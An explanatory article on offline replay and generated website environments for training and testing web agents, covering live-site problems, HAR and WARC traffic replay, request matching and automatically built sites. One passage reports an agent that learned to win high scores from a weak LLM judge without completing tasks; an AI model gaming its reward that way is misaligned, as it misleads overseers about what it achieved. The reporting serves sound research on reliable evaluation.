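# Offline replay environments for training web agents: deterministic replay, controllable sites and the gap to live websites

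## Why web agents are trained and tested away from live websites

A web agent is an AI model that operates a web browser to carry out a person's request, written in ordinary language. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has an answer or has finished the job. Many current agents are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and they work from screenshots of the pages.

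Researchers do much of their training and testing of web agents on offline sites, which run on their own machines with no connection to the real websites. Some are recordings of a real website, and others are working imitations with their own code and data. Researchers use them because a live website, meaning one on the public internet under its owner's control, changes without notice, often blocks automated visitors, and gives researchers no way to restore an earlier state.

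### How a web agent works and learns

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) reproduces a short run in which an agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to the US postcode 98011. The agent first received an observation consisting of a screenshot of the browser, the current page's address and a list of open tabs. It wrote some reasoning and then issued an action, or in this case three: it clicked the search box of a doctor directory, typed "dentist" and pressed Enter. The browser loaded a page of results, the agent received a new screenshot, and the loop began again. In the second step the agent opened the rating filter, in the third it selected five stars and applied the filter, and in the fourth it named a dentist 0.2 miles away and declared the task done.

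The answer was wrong because the agent never entered the postcode. The directory had searched around the town of Quincy, Washington, and measured the 0.2 miles from there. The site showed no error, so somebody had to compare the request with the screenshots to find out that the attempt had failed.

At step $t$, the website is in a state $s_t$, which includes things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a database. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals part of that state and chooses an action $a_t$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. On a live website, the researcher can neither choose the starting state nor hold $T$ fixed, and these two limits cause many of the problems described below.

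Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of the two main ways to train agents, teaches a model to imitate the actions in stored trajectories, usually successful ones produced by people or a stronger model. Yang and colleagues began training a 4-billion-parameter model on 412 trajectories from a 235-billion-parameter model. SFT needs the website only for collecting the trajectories.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts and rewards it according to how well they went. In OpenWebRL the agent tries each task five times, and each attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then compares the attempts with one another:

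$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_5)}$$

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in five succeeds, its $A_i$ is 2 and the others have −0.5 (using the population standard deviation). If all five end the same way, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so OpenWebRL discards the group.

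Evaluation uses the same loop with learning switched off. The agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, and researchers report the share it completes. WebVoyager, with 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136, are two sets that come up often in this field.

### What training and testing need from a website

RL needs a starting point that it can repeat exactly, because comparing five attempts makes sense only if all five began from the same place. If two of them hit a page that failed to load, both would earn zero, and training would discourage whatever the agent had done up to that point, even if it was sensible. RL also needs many attempts, most of them in parallel. OpenWebRL's main experiment alone used about 54,000 trajectories. The agent must be free to make mistakes, because it learns partly by trying things that turn out badly. The success signal also has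 to be right nearly all the time, or the agent will learn the signal's errors.

Evaluation needs far fewer attempts, but the starting state must stay the same for longer, because a score from March is of little use in November if the tasks have changed in between. SFT needs the least, although its stored trajectories become outdated once the owner redesigns the site.

### Where live websites fall short

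Tasks on live websites are hard partly because the sites change between visits. In an example from *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), an online shop may show different products on its home page at every visit, so the same clicks lead somewhere else. Tasks also expire over months. *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that rebuilt 153 websites for offline use, found that site changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had earlier checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They built Online-Mind2Web partly in response and promise to replace its tasks as they expire. Replacing tasks keeps the set usable, but scores from a year apart may then refer to somewhat different tasks. A subtler problem arises when a task still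 works but its correct answer has changed, which, as *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, makes the stored answer unreliable as ground truth.

Many sites also block automated visitors. In WebHarbor's experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, even though Xue and colleagues had excluded websites with strong bot protection when they assembled the set. The sites may have tightened their defences since then, or WebHarbor's browsers may have looked more suspicious than the earlier ones. The block rate also depends on the visitor's browser and network address, so it could differ in another experiment on the same sites.

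Running many attempts in parallel makes the blocking worse. Bai and colleagues found that the block rate rose during training because some sites reject frequent requests from one server. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed attempts on Online-Mind2Web by hand and attributed 51 to access and environment problems, such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) and pages that would not load. In these cases, the agent had typically been following a reasonable plan. Another 27 failed because of poor reasoning or missing knowledge. These runs did not use the paid browser service that the group used for its official scores, so they show the access problems without that service's help.

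Live pages are also slow. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.5 seconds per action normally and 50 to 150 milliseconds on sites served locally with animations skipped. Overall training sped up by only 30–40%, presumably because the model's own computation takes much of the time.

Mistakes on live websites can also do lasting harm. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that an untrained agent "will click random buttons, delete data, or buy $5,000 items". This is a general warning, not a report of an actual incident, but the reasoning is sound. A stray click on a live shop's order button places an order, and a sent message or an altered account is no easier to undo.

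One partial remedy is to let the agent work on the live website but block its final submission. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 153 tasks on 144 platforms, from purchases to job applications. For each task, a person first went through the whole workflow and identified the HTTP request (the message a browser sends to a server) that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent later triggers the matching request, software attached to the browser copies the request's contents and blocks it before it reaches the server. In a check on all 153 tasks, the software blocked the right request in every human reference run and never interfered with ordinary navigation.

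However, the protection covers only one known request per task. ClawBench leaves out real payments that cannot be safely intercepted, account changes that nobody could contain, mandatory phone or identity checks, and chains of several irreversible steps. An agent exploring more or less at random could presumably do damage through a request that is not intercepted. It would also never see what the site does after accepting an order.

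Most live test sets avoid the danger by asking only for information. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are essentially read-only, and WebHarbor notes that live benchmarks rarely involve logging in. Agents therefore get little training or testing on live websites in making bookings and changing accounts, which are among the jobs people might most want to hand over.

Success is also harder to verify on a live website, because researchers see only what a visitor sees. They cannot check a shop's database for an order, for example, so they mostly rely on an LLM judge, a language model that decides from screenshots and actions whether the agent did the task. Xue and colleagues built a judge that agrees with human reviewers about 85% of the time, which is good by the field's standards but still leaves many verdicts in dispute. A worse judge can ruin training. When Yang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf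 model with 8 billion parameters as the judge, training rewards rose but success in evaluation was substantially lower, because the agent had learned to get high scores from the judge without completing the tasks.

An offline site with its own database allows a more direct check. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the working database from a read-only copy before every attempt, and a program can inspect the tables after the attempt to see what the agent changed.

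### The case for training on live websites anyway

Training on live websites is still possible with enough engineering, as WebGym and OpenWebRL show. The best reason to do it is breadth. WebGym's training tasks cover 127,645 websites, too many to rebuild by hand. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from the training set, the agent's success rate on websites it had never seen peaked at 31.0%, compared with 34.5% when all the subjects were included.

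A live website also exposes the agent to the pop-ups, redirects and refusals that it will meet in use. During OpenWebRL's training, the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning dealt with CAPTCHAs, denied access and similar obstacles rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. Dealing with these obstacles may be a useful skill, or it may be effort wasted on bot detectors.

Careful scheduling can reduce both the delays caused by slow pages and the number of browser crashes. In a simple set-up, all the browsers advance in step, so the fast ones wait for the slowest page to load. WebGym lets each browser go ahead as soon as its own page is ready. With 64 CPUs and 24 GPUs, this cut the time to collect 1,800 trajectories from 264 minutes to just under 49. WebGym also keeps separate queues for opening pages, taking screenshots and carrying out actions, so that a burst of one kind does not hold up the others.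 When Bai and colleagues ran 256 browsers on those 64 CPUs, the separate queues significantly reduced the share of crashed attempts.

OpenWebRL focuses more on identifying why attempts fail. Each attempt runs in an isolated container with its own browser, so a crash or stale cookie in one cannot affect the others, and 80 to 100 containers run at once. The system retries the opening page several times. It allows 45 seconds for a browser step, with two retries, and ten minutes for a whole attempt. It records why each attempt ended, such as completion, running out of steps, a malformed action or a failed container, along with diagnostics like server latency and memory use. It can then exclude attempts that failed because of infrastructure or a judge timeout from the training update. Discarding groups with identical rewards also helps, since it removes tasks on which the same obstacle stopped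 every attempt. Groups in which the site blocked only some of the attempts are harder to detect.

Hosts that repeatedly fail to respond or that resist automation can be put on a blacklist. WebGym keeps a similar list, using the language model GPT-4o to detect whether a site has blocked the agent. These lists avoid a lot of wasted effort, but they also bias training towards websites that tolerate bots, which reduces the variety that justified using live sites. OpenWebRL kept only about 2,200 of its 292,000 raw tasks for RL, after removing near-duplicates, overlaps with the test sets, fragments of larger tasks, and tasks on obscure or unstable sites.

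OpenWebRL's main training run took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. A typical run also needed 43,200 calls to a commercial judge, costing roughly $545, until the group trained a smaller judge of its own. Offline training would need most of that computing too. The expense more specific to working live is a rented browser service, which solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable during official evaluation. Yang and colleagues admit that this service makes exact reproduction less accessible to academic groups. The approach clearly works, since their 4-billion-parameter agent completed 67% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, but nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions. This is Kar and colleagues' main complaint about live training. If the score changes after a researcher alters one part of the training recipe, the cause may be a change in the websites instead.

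### From stored traffic to self-hosted sites

The idea of training web agents offline predates today's language-model agents. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to real websites, so they needed tasks with clear rewards that would survive "the transience of the web". They had crowdworkers write questions and demonstrate how to answer them on real sites with a mouse and keyboard. They also stored the HTTP traffic to create a reproducible offline approximation of each site.

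In 2023, Mind2Web extended coverage to 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, with snapshots of the pages people visited while doing the tasks. Xue and colleagues point out that the snapshots hold only portions of each site, so an agent can only follow the path that a human annotator took. According to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), any deviation from the stored path counts as a failure, even if the agent finds another valid route.

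*WebArena* (2023) instead ran complete websites on the researchers' own machines, citing CAPTCHAs, unpredictable content changes and configuration changes as obstacles to fair comparison over time. It built the sites with the kind of open-source software that many real sites use and filled them with data from their real counterparts. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, plan an efficient route and write it into a file in a code repository. The agent can take wrong turns and go back because the pages respond to its actions. This approach limited coverage to 812 tasks on only a handful of sites.

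### Recorded sites and controllable sites

Today's offline sites are either recorded or controllable. A recorded site stores the responses a real website sent and replays them. A controllable site has its own working code and data, and the researcher sets its starting state, content and difficulty.

A recorded site keeps the real design, text and clutter, but lacks anything that wasn't recorded. If the agent searches for a term that wasn't searched for during recording, there may be no stored response to return. Tasks that change something, such as adding an item to a basket and finding it there later, are also hard to capture, and some websites can't be recorded stably at all. Kar and colleagues collected 15,600 recorded environments with matching tasks, keeping a session only if their recording agent could complete its task on the replayed version. This is a sensible quality check, but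 it must favour tasks that an existing agent can already do.

Agents can place orders, log in and send messages on controllable sites without risk, and the sites can be reset on command. However, there is no assurance that any real website looks or behaves the same way. Rebuilding a large commercial site in full is impractical, so builders reproduce the parts their tasks need, and the rest is often incomplete. In WebHarbor's pilot study of 26 rebuilt websites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Fixing such faults required human work, and 57 contributors worked for about five months to produce the 153 finished sites.

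Generating sites automatically is much cheaper. *WebFactory* (2026) uses language models to help write sites in ten families, including shopping, travel and employment. Kar and colleagues had a coding agent produce 2,810 small sites, accepting that these might differ from the real web. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for several kinds of digital environment, drew all 10,000 tasks in its web RL suite from generated sites like these.

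Owning the site does not automatically make it clear whether an agent succeeded, either. The sites in *Weblica* have no server and keep values such as basket contents in browser storage, and Kar and colleagues still used an LLM judge to decide the rewards.

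## Recording a real website and replaying its traffic

To make a recorded site, researchers visit the real website in a browser while software saves every request and response. Traffic replay means answering a browser's later requests with those saved responses. A modern page rarely sends exactly the same requests twice, so the hard part is matching each new request to the right saved response.

### What a page load contains

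To open a page, a browser first requests an HTML document, which holds the page's text and structure. It turns the document into a tree of elements, applies the style rules, works out the size and position of each element and paints the result. During this process, it also requests the style sheets, images and scripts that the document refers to. The scripts may then change the tree or send more requests. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a study of tools for measuring how websites behave, reports about 778,500 requests across 8,544 sites from a list of 10,000 popular ones, or roughly 91 per site.

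Each request has an address, a method (usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something) and headers, which carry details such as cookies and the preferred language. A POST request normally also has a body, such as the contents of a form. The response has headers and a body too. A recording needs all of these because the scripts on a page may depend on any of them.

A recording also needs the data calls that scripts make after the HTML has arrived. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes how sites such as Twitter, Instagram and CNN send little more than a skeleton page with scripts, which then fetch the content from other addresses, typically as JSON, a text format for data. If a recorder saved only the HTML, the replayed page would be nearly empty.

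Saving only the finished page doesn't work either. Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *Jawa* that web archives which keep only a page's final state break the interactions its scripts would have handled later. An agent could view such a page but not open its menus.

### The HAR and WARC file formats

Two file formats are common for storing this traffic. HAR, short for HTTP Archive, is a JSON file containing a single object named "log". According to a draft specification from the web standards body W3C, the log lists entries, one per request, and optionally the pages the requests belong to. The group responsible never published the draft and eventually abandoned it, but the format is still in use. Odvarko announced the current version in *HAR 1.2 released* (2010).

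Playwright, a library that lets a program control a browser, can write and replay HAR files. According to its *Mock APIs* guide, an entry in these files includes headers, cookies, content and timings, and a developer can edit the stored responses by hand.

WARC (Web ARChive) is a file format that comes from libraries and archives that save web pages in bulk. The Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format* describes a WARC file as a series of records, each with a header giving its date, type and length, followed by the content. The eight record types include requests, responses and "revisit" records, which note a duplicate without storing it in full. Software can compress each record separately, so a replayer can read one record without unpacking the whole file. WARC has been an international standard since 2009, and IIPC's *WARC 1.0* specification covers request headers and other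 control information as well as the content.

The choice between the two formats probably matters little for training agents. Hantke and colleagues note that both hold largely the same information, and when they replayed thousands of sites from each, the two sets of replays differed from the original visits by almost the same amount.

### Matching new requests to old responses

By default, Playwright matches a new request to a stored one only if they have the same URL and method and, for POST requests, the same body. If several stored requests match, Playwright picks the one with the most matching headers. If none match, it aborts the request.

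Strict matching fails when a page puts a value that changes between visits into a request. Suppose a shop's search page sends the search term, the page number, the current time and a token identifying the visitor's session. During recording, the browser requests `/search?q=lamp&page=1&ts=1001&sid=k7`. When an agent runs the same search in the replay, the browser requests `/search?q=lamp&page=1&ts=5215&sid=m2`. The time and the token differ, so the replayer finds no match, which is called a cache miss, and the list of lamps never appears.

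Replayers usually solve this by normalising requests, which means removing the changeable parts before comparing them. If $V$ is the set of parameters to ignore, the replayer stores each response under a key $k_V(r)$, which is the request $r$ without the parameters in $V$. With $V = \{ts, sid\}$, both lamp searches have the key `/search?q=lamp&page=1`, so the replayer returns the stored results.

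Removing too much causes the opposite error. Suppose that someone notices the page number changing during the recording and adds it to $V$:

| Request for the lamp search | Key without time and token | Key without page number as well |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, `page=1&ts=1001&sid=k7` | `q=lamp&page=1` | `q=lamp` |
| Recording, `page=2&ts=1016&sid=k7` | `q=lamp&page=2` | `q=lamp` |
| Replay, `page=2&ts=5230&sid=m2` | `q=lamp&page=2` | `q=lamp` |

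The key in the last column is the same for both pages of results, so the replayer may return the first page again when an agent clicks "next". The site shows no error, so the agent might reasonably conclude that the shop has only one page of lamps. Training would then discourage a correct click.

A false match is more dangerous than a miss because it doesn't leave a failed request in the log. Weigle and colleagues found a similar problem at the Internet Archive, whose replay tool replaces a missing file with the copy saved nearest in time. In almost 15,000 saved copies of CNN's home page from 2015 and 2016, the HTML and the stories beneath the main one were saved more than two days apart, and in the worst case 90 days apart. In a sample of 600 copies saved over about ten months, 45 showed the same lead headline. A reader would have had trouble noticing the mismatch because CNN doesn't print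 the date prominently on the page.

As in the lamp example, a visitor sees a page that looks fine but contains the wrong content, though the cause was different. The archive's main crawler saves HTML without running the page's scripts, so it had often collected the page and its data at different times. Recording with a real browser, as the web-agent projects below do, collects them together.

Simple normalisation also fails for some scripts. *Paper Summary* (2025), by Old Dominion University's web-archiving group, describes a Google advertising script that puts a random value into the host name of the address from which it loads an ad. Removing parameters from the end of the address doesn't help, because the random value is at the start. The group suggests fuzzy matching, which accepts the most similar stored address instead of requiring an identical one.

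### How Weblica-Cache finds the rules automatically

A parameter called `id` might identify a session on one website and a product on another, so no single set of rules is safe for every site. Writing rules by hand for thousands of sites would take too long. Kar and colleagues automated the rule writing for Weblica-Cache, the recorded half of their training collection.

In one pipeline, an agent based on a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model carries out a task on the live website while Playwright records all the traffic with every parameter intact. The system then indexes the responses by normalised request, using addresses, headers and POST bodies. It has several levels of matching, so a request that has no match at one level can still match at a looser one.

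Next, the pipeline plays the session back and collects the misses. It uses fuzzy matching to find the recorded request that each miss likely corresponds to, then notes which parameters changed. Because playback repeats the same session, a page number should stay the same, while a timestamp or session token will differ. The comparison therefore separates the parameters that describe the agent's request from those that describe the visit.

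It won't always be easy to separate values that change on their own from values the agent chooses. A hotel site, for example, might fill in tomorrow's date as the default check-in. That date would change between recording and playback, as a timestamp does, but if the replay system ignored it when matching requests, an agent would see the same rooms whichever night it chose.

The pipeline turns its reports of changed parameters into caching rules for that site. It also creates synthetic responses for endpoints (addresses that receive requests from scripts) that don't affect the task, such as analytics services that log each click. Without a response, a script may wait or retry, so the synthetic one lets the page continue.

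The pipeline then tests the rules by replaying the session with the network cut off. Otherwise, the live website could supply a response missing from the recording, and the recording would seem complete until the site changed.

Finally, Kar and colleagues kept only the sessions in which the agent could still complete its task on the recorded version of the site, which left 15,600 recorded environments and matching tasks. The tasks came from InstaV3, a collection of automatically written tasks covering 146,000 websites.

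The last check establishes that each recording contains at least one route to success, but it gives less assurance about other routes. During reinforcement learning, an agent often takes actions that the recording agent never took. If the recording lacks the data for such an action, even a sensible detour fails, and training will favour staying close to the recorded route. This matters less for looking up a fact on two or three pages than for comparing a dozen products, which leaves more room for detours.

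### TRACE, a small toolkit for recording demonstrations

Weblica-Cache is designed for scale, while *TRACE* (Trajectory Recording and Capture Environments) is an open-source toolkit that turns one person's demonstration into an offline site. The person starts a specially equipped browser, describes the task, completes it on the real website and presses Enter. The toolkit saves a HAR file, the page's resources and the browser's stored data, along with screenshots, video and snapshots of the page structure.

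Scripts then clean up the recording. They convert the raw mouse and keyboard events into a list of actions, move login details into a separate field so that others can substitute dummy ones, and list hosts to ignore, such as advertising and analytics services. During replay, *TRACE* aborts requests to these hosts instead of inventing replies as Weblica-Cache does.

For other requests, the toolkit first looks for a stored request with the same method and address. If there is none, it looks for the one whose path and query string (the parameters in the address) are most similar, character by character. When several candidates remain plausible, a language model picks one, and the toolkit saves the choice so that later runs get the same response. The toolkit doesn't contact the live network unless the user explicitly allows it as a fallback.

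The first release contains six tasks, which took less than 40 minutes to collect. In one, the person signs in to GitHub, stars a repository and follows a user. In another, they sign in to Amazon and buy a lacrosse ball that is already in the basket. This is fast compared with the months of work behind many hand-built sites. Logins and payments are also safe to repeat because nothing reaches the real company.

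Six tasks are too few to show how reliable the matching is, though, and *TRACE* doesn't report how agents perform on them. The similarity comparison could also produce false matches, because it compares the path and query string, while a shop may put order details in the request body. Two different orders sent to the same address could therefore get the same confirmation.

### Short tasks in WARC-Bench

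*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these problems by using tasks that fit inside a recording. The benchmark, from the software company Uniphore, tests subtasks, which are small, self-contained parts of a longer job, each of which a person could finish in 1 to 20 actions. Examples include choosing departure and return dates, moving a slider to 40 and selecting a font from a menu.

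The replayer is lightweight software that serves a recorded site to a Chromium browser controlled by Playwright. Each environment consists of one WARC file, a starting address and sometimes the time of the recording. Adding an environment requires making another recording. Every attempt gets its own copy of the environment, so one agent's actions can't affect another's. If the WARC file contains everything a page needs, the page can look exactly like the original. If something essential is missing, the replayer shows an error.

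The benchmark has 438 tasks, 238 for development and 200 for the final test. Srivastava and colleagues recorded 29 real websites, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth, and wrote the tasks for them by hand. They also had a language model generate 62 artificial sites, which they stored in the same format. All 200 test tasks and 60 of the development tasks use real websites. Small programs check whether the agent succeeded, for example by reading a slider's final value.

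Short tasks suit recordings partly because they give an agent fewer chances to leave the recorded material. Suppose each action independently has a 98% chance of needing only recorded data. A 5-action task then stays inside the recording about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$), and a 40-action task about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40}$). Real actions aren't independent, and some are much riskier than others, but the chance of needing unrecorded data still grows with the length of the task.

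A recorded site is far more interactive than a set of screenshots, mainly because many of its controls run in the browser. An airline's date picker, for example, is a script that the browser downloaded with the page. When an agent opens it, moves to the next month and clicks a date, the script redraws the calendar without sending anything to the airline. Sliders, tabs, drop-down menus, form fields and passenger counters usually work the same way, as does sorting a table whose rows have already arrived. All of these keep working in a recording, in any order, including combinations that nobody tried while recording.

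Pressing "search" is different because the airline's server has to find the flights. The replay can return a list of flights only if somebody ran that search, or one with the same normalised request, during recording. In the airline tasks that Srivastava and colleagues give as examples, the agent has to pick dates, enter three adults and a 14-year-old child, or swap the two airports, but never has to find out what flights are available.

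The benchmark is not trivial, even with this restriction. Claude Sonnet 4.0, the best of the 2025 models tested, completed 64.8% of the test tasks. On the 60 real-website tasks in the development set, it completed 81.7%, compared with 87.1% for three human participants. Srivastava and colleagues also ran six models on most of WebArena, whose tasks are longer, and the models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks except that second and third place were swapped. This is weak evidence, because two of the six models were fine-tuned versions of two others, but it suggests that a recording of one small widget tests a skill that matters in longer tasks.

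### What a recording cannot do

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a project that rebuilds real websites automatically, describes the interactions possible in a replay as limited by the captured content and by what the replayer can do. If nobody followed a link during recording, the page it leads to is missing from the replay. More recording helps with links, since a crawler could visit every page of a modest site. It helps much less with search boxes and forms, because the number of possible entries is practically unlimited.

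Srivastava and colleagues report that sites often can't be archived if they use Cloudflare, which provides bot protection, or block robots in other ways. They chose their 29 websites partly because those could be archived. Blocking is less of a problem for recording than for live training, because the recording browser has to get through only once, but recorded sites still under-represent the most heavily defended part of the web. Pages that keep a connection open, for example to show chat messages or changing prices, also need extra work. Playwright handles these connections, known as WebSockets, with a separate tool in which the developer writes code to supply the replies.

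Even sites that record successfully may behave differently when replayed. Hantke and colleagues saved HAR and WARC files of the same visits and replayed them. They counted how often each site's scripts called certain browser functions for styling and for passing messages between parts of a page. Across 8,150 sites, only 54% of these counts matched the original visit, for both formats. In about 42% of cases, the replay made fewer calls. A few replays made more, which the researchers attribute to responses arriving with no network delay, so recurring calls started earlier.

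Advertising was one cause of the missing calls. In one example, the live page loaded an ad after a few seconds, but the replay showed only a static logo. Sites with Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls when replayed, probably because the scripts could no longer communicate with Cloudflare's servers.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for web agents. An agent can book a table even if the ad beside the form is missing, and Hantke and colleagues used general replay tools without the site-specific rules that Kar and colleagues generate. Still, the measurement shows that a page can load from a recording while its code runs differently, which is a good reason to test each recording with an actual task.

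The content of a recording is also frozen. This keeps the stored answers correct for evaluation, but an agent in training never sees changes such as a shop selling out of an item. The browser used to replay the recording, however, will change unless someone keeps the old version. Hantke and colleagues give the example of Chromium, which until 2015 loaded insecure scripts on otherwise secure pages and then began to block them. A page recorded before that change may lose some of its functions in a newer browser.

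The most serious limit of replay is that it cannot respond correctly to an unrecorded action that changes something on the server. Suppose a recording includes a hotel booking for 3 May. The replayer can return the stored confirmation when an agent makes the same booking. If the agent books 4 May instead, no stored response is right, because the confirmation would have to come from the hotel's code and database, which the recording doesn't contain.

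Even repeating the recorded booking can produce errors. The browser sends the same request for the guest's list of reservations before and after the booking, but the live website returns an empty list the first time and a list showing 3 May the second. A replayer that selects responses only by matching requests cannot determine which of the two to return. It could return them in the order they were recorded, but this would be right only for agents that viewed the list at the same points as the person or model that made the recording. An agent that checked the list twice before booking would see a reservation it had not yet made.

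The exception is a website that keeps such changes in the browser. If a shop's script saves the basket in the browser's storage and draws the basket page from it, an agent can add and remove items offline, at least until checkout. But most bookings, messages and account settings have to reach a server, which is one reason Kar and colleagues generated websites as well as recording them.

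## Building a website that can be controlled

When an agent submits a hotel booking form on a controllable site, the site's code checks the dates against its own data, stores the reservation and produces a confirmation page. A recorded site can't confirm a booking that nobody made during recording.

Building a controllable website means writing its code and filling in its data, which could take weeks of expert work by hand. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and repair software, can now do most of this for a few dollars. It is harder to check whether the finished site works and whether it resembles the websites an agent will use later.

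### One build from start to finish

In *WebFactory*, coding agents use the same method to build ten types of site: shopping, food delivery, hotels, flights, car rental, event tickets, short-term rentals, jobs, email and company information. Seven of these are for buying or booking something, a kind of task that live test sets mostly leave out.

An agent starts building the hotel site by setting up a project in React and Next.js, two widely used tools for making web interfaces. It adds a shared kit of forms, tables, pop-up windows, hover menus and drag-and-drop elements. Separate layouts for phones and desktop computers add some variety. Sharing a kit saves work, but presumably also makes a date picker on the hotel site look much like one on the flight site.

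Next, the agent writes the site's content into a data file with a version number. For a hotel site, the file would list the properties, room types and prices, how they are related, and the standard views that show them, such as a list of results or a checkout page. Fixed random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices) ensure that a second build produces the same hotels at the same prices.

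The agent then writes a map of the site in a machine-readable file. The map lists the pages and the permitted moves between them. For example, a search leads to a list of hotels, and clicking on a hotel opens its page. For each page, the map also lists what a visitor can do there and how a program can find the relevant buttons and fields. Common sequences, such as browsing, opening a product and adding it to the basket, have their own entries.

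The site opens with a user already logged in and a profile filled in, and a build setting turns off bot detection. This removes obstacles unrelated to the task, so a failed attempt is more likely to reflect the agent's ability than interference from a CAPTCHA. However, the agent never practises logging in.

Finally, the agent packages the site, map, data and evaluation scripts under one version number. Researchers can make the tasks harder by enlarging the catalogue, using more awkward controls such as nested menus, or requiring more steps.

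### Generating tasks with known answers

Someone who writes tasks for a live website has to look around it first and may still ask for a page that doesn't exist or a product the shop doesn't sell. On a controllable site, a program can read the data file and write only tasks that have an answer. Suppose that the hotel site has these four properties in Lisbon:

| Hotel | Price per night | Rating | Pool |
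|---|---|---|---|
| Alfama | $95 | 4.6 | No |
| Baixa | $140 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Chiado | $120 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Graça | $165 | 4.7 | Yes |

A template might read "Find the cheapest hotel in [city] with [amenity] and a rating of at least [number]". If the program fills in Lisbon, a pool and 4, the only correct answer is Baixa. An agent that ignores the pool will choose Alfama, and one that ignores the rating will choose Chiado. If the program had picked a minimum rating of 4.8, no hotel would qualify, so the program would discard the task. It would also discard the task if Graça cost $140, the same as Baixa, because there would be two correct answers.

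*WebFactory* generates some of its tasks from templates like this one. For longer or more unusual tasks, it prompts a language model with extracts from the map and samples of the data. Depending on the task, the agent must find information or change something, for example by adding a phone with a particular amount of storage to the basket.

Each candidate task then goes through automatic checks. One program confirms that the fields mentioned in the task exist in the data, and another confirms that the relevant items are visible after the agent applies the filters. A dry run follows the expected route through the map. For tasks that involve answering a question, the data must contain exactly one answer. The system stores each accepted task with a difficulty label and its gold path, a known correct sequence of steps.

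*WebFactory* measured how much the map and the data contribute by generating 80 tasks under each of four conditions and checking how many an agent could carry out on the sites. When the model had neither the map nor the data, 31.3% of the tasks (25 of 80) were executable. When it had both, 86.3% (69) were. Supplying only one of the two gave results between 56% and 63%. Those two results differ by five tasks, which is too small a difference to show whether the map or the data matters more. The share of complex, multi-step tasks also rose, from 8.2% to 35.7%.

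The system is designed to prevent infeasible tasks, but 11 of the 80 tasks didn't work even with full access. The tasks may have been counted before the automatic checks removed the bad ones.

Requiring a single correct answer also narrows the kinds of requests an agent sees. People often ask for something like a nice hotel near the old town, which several answers would satisfy. A template that needs one answer can't produce that request, so the agent gets little practice at weighing vague preferences or asking what the person meant.

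### Sites generated from tasks, skills or rules

*WebFactory* builds a site and then looks for tasks in it. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. It starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot of a real page from Common Crawl, a public web archive, as a design reference. A language model first writes 8 to 10 tasks for the site. It then uses the tasks to derive the types of data the site needs, a list of up to 12 pages, and a set of functions that all the pages must share. It writes the pages last.

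The shared functions deal with a common fault in generated websites. Language models write single pages well, but pages they write separately often don't work together. A product page might save an item under one name while the basket page looks for another, so the basket would always appear empty.

The system also writes tests from the tasks and the data. If the shop has two products under $50, at $29.99 and $45, the test for that search passes only if the search returns exactly those two. When a test fails, the model receives the expected result, the actual result and the relevant code, and tries to fix the code. On a site selling industrial equipment, for example, the function for requesting a product demonstration returned nothing, and the model repaired it in the next round.

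The repair loop allows up to eight rounds, after which 1.5% of the sites still had failing tests. Without the loop, the system's score on WebGen-Bench, a test of generated websites, fell by three or five points (the paper gives both figures). Human reviewers checked 100 sampled tasks, along with the program that scores each one, and approved 95.

These tests cover only the functions that the tasks need. Zhang and colleagues argue that faults elsewhere don't affect learning, because an agent interacts with only a narrow part of the site. The argument works best for an agent that already stays close to the task, but agents wander much more early in reinforcement learning. If most of the links an agent tries away from the expected route do nothing, it could learn not to explore, which would serve it poorly on real websites.

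InfiniteWeb sites keep baskets and orders in the browser's local storage, so they need no server. They have no login pages by design. Each site takes roughly 20 minutes to generate and costs about $1.93 in model use.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate website for each task. A planning model first sets a level from one to three on each of seven difficulty scales, including navigation depth, visual complexity and the reasoning required. Another model looks up real product information, news text and images, then builds a static site around the plan. Because a static site sends all its files to the browser, an agent could look for the answer in the code, so the builder encrypts the data.

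A refinement stage then adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and network delays, whereas *WebFactory* removes such obstacles. Clean sites make it easier to tell why an agent failed, but Yuan and colleagues argue that clean sites make agents look more robust than they are. Because researchers control the code, they should be able to build a clean site for diagnosing failures and switch the disturbances on later to test robustness.

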